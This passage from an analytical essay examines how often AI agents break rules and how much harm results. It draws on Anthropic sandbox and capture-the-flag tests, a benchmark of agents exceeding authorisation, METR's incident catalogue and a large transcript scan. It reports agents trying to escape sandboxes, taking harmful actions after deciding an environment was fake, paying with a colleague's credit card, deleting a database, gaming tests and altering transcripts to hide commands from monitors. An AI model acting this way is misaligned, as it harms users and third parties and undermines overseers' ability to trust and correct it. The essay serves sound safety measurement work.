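The models are listed roughly from oldest to newest. From Opus 4.7 onwards, attempts to leave the sandbox became rarer with every model except Mythos 5. (Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.) Severely harmful actions in the exercise show no such decline. Chance can move a rate from 150 runs by about seven points either way, so the order of the three oldest models means little. Even so, Mythos 5.1 took such actions more often than Opus 4.6 did, and Sonnet 5, which is neither the oldest nor the newest, had the lowest rate.

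Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight models, never tried to leave the sandbox, so greater capability doesn't make every kind of violation more common. Anthropic suspects that most of the differences between models in the sandbox test come from reward hacking learned in flawed training tasks, and that removing such tasks helped the newer models, but it has not confirmed a cause.

Mythos 5 is harder to fit into any trend. Anthropic partly blames its decision to leave out the training that rewarded accepting failure. Its pre-release alignment tests had rated the model about level with the earlier Mythos Preview, and the small drop from leaving out the training was within the usual variation between training runs. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 would not have predicted anything close to 82%. For estimating expected harm, the size of these jumps between releases matters as much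 as the average direction.

### Why the rates are too high

The auditor adapts to the model to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. The scenarios also rely on conditions, such as an impossible task, and nobody knows how often these occur in real use. The results depend on details of how the auditor works, so Anthropic is wary of using them to make fine-grained rankings of the models.

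A bigger complication is that, like Mythos 5, the newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had stated that the environment was fake. They were right, and sometimes had good reason to think so. For example, an AI model plays the people in the scenario, and their messages can sound AI-written.

The measured rate depends on how often a model concludes that its environment is simulated and how often it then does something harmful. If a model reaches that conclusion in 60% of runs and acts harmfully in half of those, its rate is 30%. If a more convincing simulation reduced the 60% to 20%, the rate would drop to 10%, although the model had not changed. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 suspected a simulation less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to do something severe when they did.

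These violations can still do harm. In the package run, Mythos 5 also concluded that the real internet was a simulation. Many training tasks are simulations, so models may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was fake. It once paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

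The rates also depend heavily on the situation, so a single violation rate for Opus 5 would hide large differences. When Anthropic had nine models continue the Opus 4.7 attack, Opus 5 held back in just under half of the replays. In the same test on the package run, starting from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 held back every time. Where the research model had begun to attack its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

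### Small violations during training

Anthropic also measured behaviour in situations that were not designed to provoke violations. It used an AI model to search training episodes for cases in which the model being trained recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and acted against the constraint. These cases are close to the definition of a violation. Late in training, the rates were 2.6% for Opus 4.6, 2.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.0% for Mythos 5, 2.7% for Opus 5 and 2.5% for Mythos 5.1.

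These rates barely change between generations, and most of the violations were petty. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check its actions. In 0.1%, it reasoned that it could disregard a safety warning. The mix of training tasks differed between models, so small differences in the rates are not meaningful. But Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of petty violations and by far the highest rate of severely harmful actions in the exercise, so a low rate of everyday violations evidently does not guarantee a low rate of serious ones.

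More serious self-justification has declined in newer Claude models. Anthropic ran 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, five times each per model, and had an AI model score the results from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, while Opus 5 averaged 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.6. The decline was uneven, because Mythos Preview scored about 2.4 and the later Mythos 5 scored about 4.

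### Exceeding authority when there is no need to

The tasks in Anthropic's two scenarios had no permitted solution, much like the shunters' work under British Rail's rules. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks that always had a permitted solution. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's authorisation. They turned these into 286 tasks, each with a written record of the instruction, what counted as finishing, and which actions were outside the assignment.

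In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account exceeds its authority, even if its diagnosis is correct. The test environment doesn't block the forbidden action, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions. Each task also contains a source of pressure, such as a message from another person or a note in a file.

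The researchers ran every task with four models, each in three agent programs and at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. Averages for the four models ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lowest. The combination with the highest rate, 26.6%, used GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the pressure came from an ordinary circumstance or an instruction planted by an attacker.

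| | Ordinary pressure | Malicious instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| **GLM 5.3** | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| **All four** | 23.5% | 17.6% |

Agents committed violations more often under ordinary pressure than when attackers targeted them. One possible reason is that developers have trained their models heavily to resist planted instructions and much less to resist ordinary pressure.

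Across the 24 combinations, the share of tasks that agents completed did not correlate with how often they exceeded their authority. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Jha and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning did not reduce accidental meltdowns, and that unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity appeared in models of every size and capability level.

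The most direct evidence on expected harm comes from 91 other pairs of tasks. In one version of each, the forbidden action would directly harm somebody's safety or privacy, and in the other it would not. Agents took the forbidden action 17.9% of the time when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a gap that could easily be chance. Agents in this study were therefore hardly more careful when the stakes were high. If they had been much more careful, severe violations would have been far rarer than minor ones, and expected harm would have been lower than the overall rate suggests.

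Agents that asked the user a question before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may prevent violations, or agents that ask may already be more cautious. Either way, the finding makes one of Anthropic's training choices look worse. The released version of Mythos 5 had additional training that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

Zhang and colleagues counted forbidden actions whatever the reason for them, so the 19.2% is not strictly a violation rate. Some of the agents may have misread the instruction or sincerely believed they had permission. The figure also doesn't measure how often agents take forbidden actions in ordinary use, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures and added pressure. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out any overstepping the researchers had not listed in advance, and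 each run was limited to five minutes. In other cases, agents have often broken rules much later than that.

### METR's catalogue: severity without a rate

Zhang and colleagues recorded whether a forbidden action could directly harm somebody, but did not grade how far the agent went. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades this for cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. By June 2026 the catalogue held 44 cases.

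METR scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier, based on how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing or to discover it.

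Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its records, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July went somewhat further by altering their transcripts to show a different command from the one the computer ran. The worst known deception therefore became more severe within a few months, but a single new case is not enough to establish a trend.

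The list can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones it thought most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 are from the reports Anthropic publishes with new models: one about Opus 4.6, seven about Opus 4.7 and 13 about Mythos Preview. This increase isn't good evidence that violations became more common, because the counts depend on how much Anthropic chose to describe, and nobody outside the company knows how many runs lie behind each incident. METR also cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or did not disclose.

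METR's scores do not measure damage either. An agent that evades a monitor to cheat on a test scores high for overreach but may hurt nobody, whereas the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so openly, with one command. The catalogue also excludes slips by design, so it can't be used to compare the two kinds of failure.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Calculating a violation rate requires counting all runs, including uneventful ones. Anthropic came closest to doing this after learning that its July search had missed an incident. It expanded the search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million, including security tests, many other evaluations, training runs and the logs of agents working for other agents. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those. Anthropic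 found the same four incidents, made up of seven runs, and no others as severe.

| Runs counted | Total | Runs with an attack or unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All transcripts in the wider search** | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| **Those with signs of internet access** | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| **Security tests in the July search** | 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
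| **Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, with open internet access** | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The rows cover different models and different definitions of misbehaviour, so they aren't strictly comparable. But most of the very large difference between their rates comes from how often the models had an opportunity to misbehave. A model in a sealed environment can't attack a stranger's server, even if it would do so given access. The rate in any set of runs is the share that gave the model an opportunity multiplied by the chance that it took one, and a transcript scan measures only the product.

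The rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 1 in 69 million. Customers' agents work with real email accounts, databases and websites all day, so they have far more opportunities to do damage than a model in a test. But the models in the four incidents had been told to attack something and ran without the filters that customers get, which is why Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

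The scan also looked only for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that deleted a failing check or wiped a database on a closed network. The reviewer was a Claude model, as was the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing in the package run was real, though the reviewer did find the known incidents again.

A lower threshold for incidents gives a much higher count. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Most of these were presumably much less serious than the four incidents. Without a common definition of an incident, a company could report almost any rate.

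### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers and users want) is low. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low".

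Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

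The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. A later and better-informed assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. It also found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, though METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

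If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the protection will weaken as models improve. Expected harm would then be low because violations are not severe, but severity rises with a model's reach, so better models would need to commit fewer violations to keep expected harm the same. METR's judgement concerns catastrophes, so there could still be a good deal of smaller harm. The risk report covered models as of 15 July, ten days before Mythos 5 began trying to get malicious code into a real project.

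Anthropic's assessment of its incidents is consistent with this. It found no new kind of misalignment in them. Mythos Preview had already used low-level computer access to search for login details, and Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. The incidents changed Anthropic's view of how severe the consequences of familiar behaviour could be. But the misconfigured internet connection contributed a lot to that severity, so the incidents don't clearly show that skill alone makes violations worse.

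### The missing measurement

Expected harm could have risen while errors fell, but these figures do not show that it did. In the capture-the-flag exercise, the share of runs with a severely harmful action fell by 60% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Expected harm would still have risen if the average damage from such a run became more than about 2.5 times as large, but nobody has measured the damage. An agent that runs for longer or has access to more accounts could easily do that much more damage, while one with narrower permissions would not.

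Tests of this size also cannot confirm that violations are rare enough. If each model in the sandbox test had 150 runs, as in the exercise, Mythos 5.1's 0% would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The newer agent in the invented example had to commit fewer than one violation in three million tasks to be no more harmful than the older one. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take nearly ten million runs without a violation.

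Some evidence suggests that ordinary failures become rarer as models become more capable. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested six models on jobs such as calendar management and customer service, and found that the more capable models were generally safer. The best scored 71 to 75 out of 100 and the weakest 63 to 68. Models like GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro mostly failed by leaving out a required step even though they understood the request, which resembles a lapse. The benchmark contains little about violations, so it cannot show whether those became rarer at the same rate.

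*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) comes closer to the comparison needed here because it counts misreadings, syntax errors and boundary violations by coding agents in one benchmark. Agents often acted without reading the relevant code or after misreading it. They changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management runs. On system tasks, up to 53% of runs altered the working environment, for example by installing software or switching code versions, and up to 79% left behind unrequested scripts. These counts can't be converted into harm, because deleting a stray script takes seconds, whereas switching versions can wipe out a day of unsaved work.

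The missing data are counts of slips and violations by successive models on the same tasks, and the damage from each, perhaps in hours of repair. Researchers would have to classify failures by whether they recur and whether the agent looks for a way around a barrier, since many slips and violations look the same from outside. Rare, severe cases would be the hardest to capture. If a model commits 50 violations per million tasks, like the newer agent in the example, a tester needs about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

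It would be cheaper to measure the two parts of the violation rate separately. Experiments like Anthropic's and AISI's can estimate how often a model crosses a limit in a tempting situation. Companies that run agents have the logs to count how often such situations arise in real work, and their repair bills would show what the damage cost.
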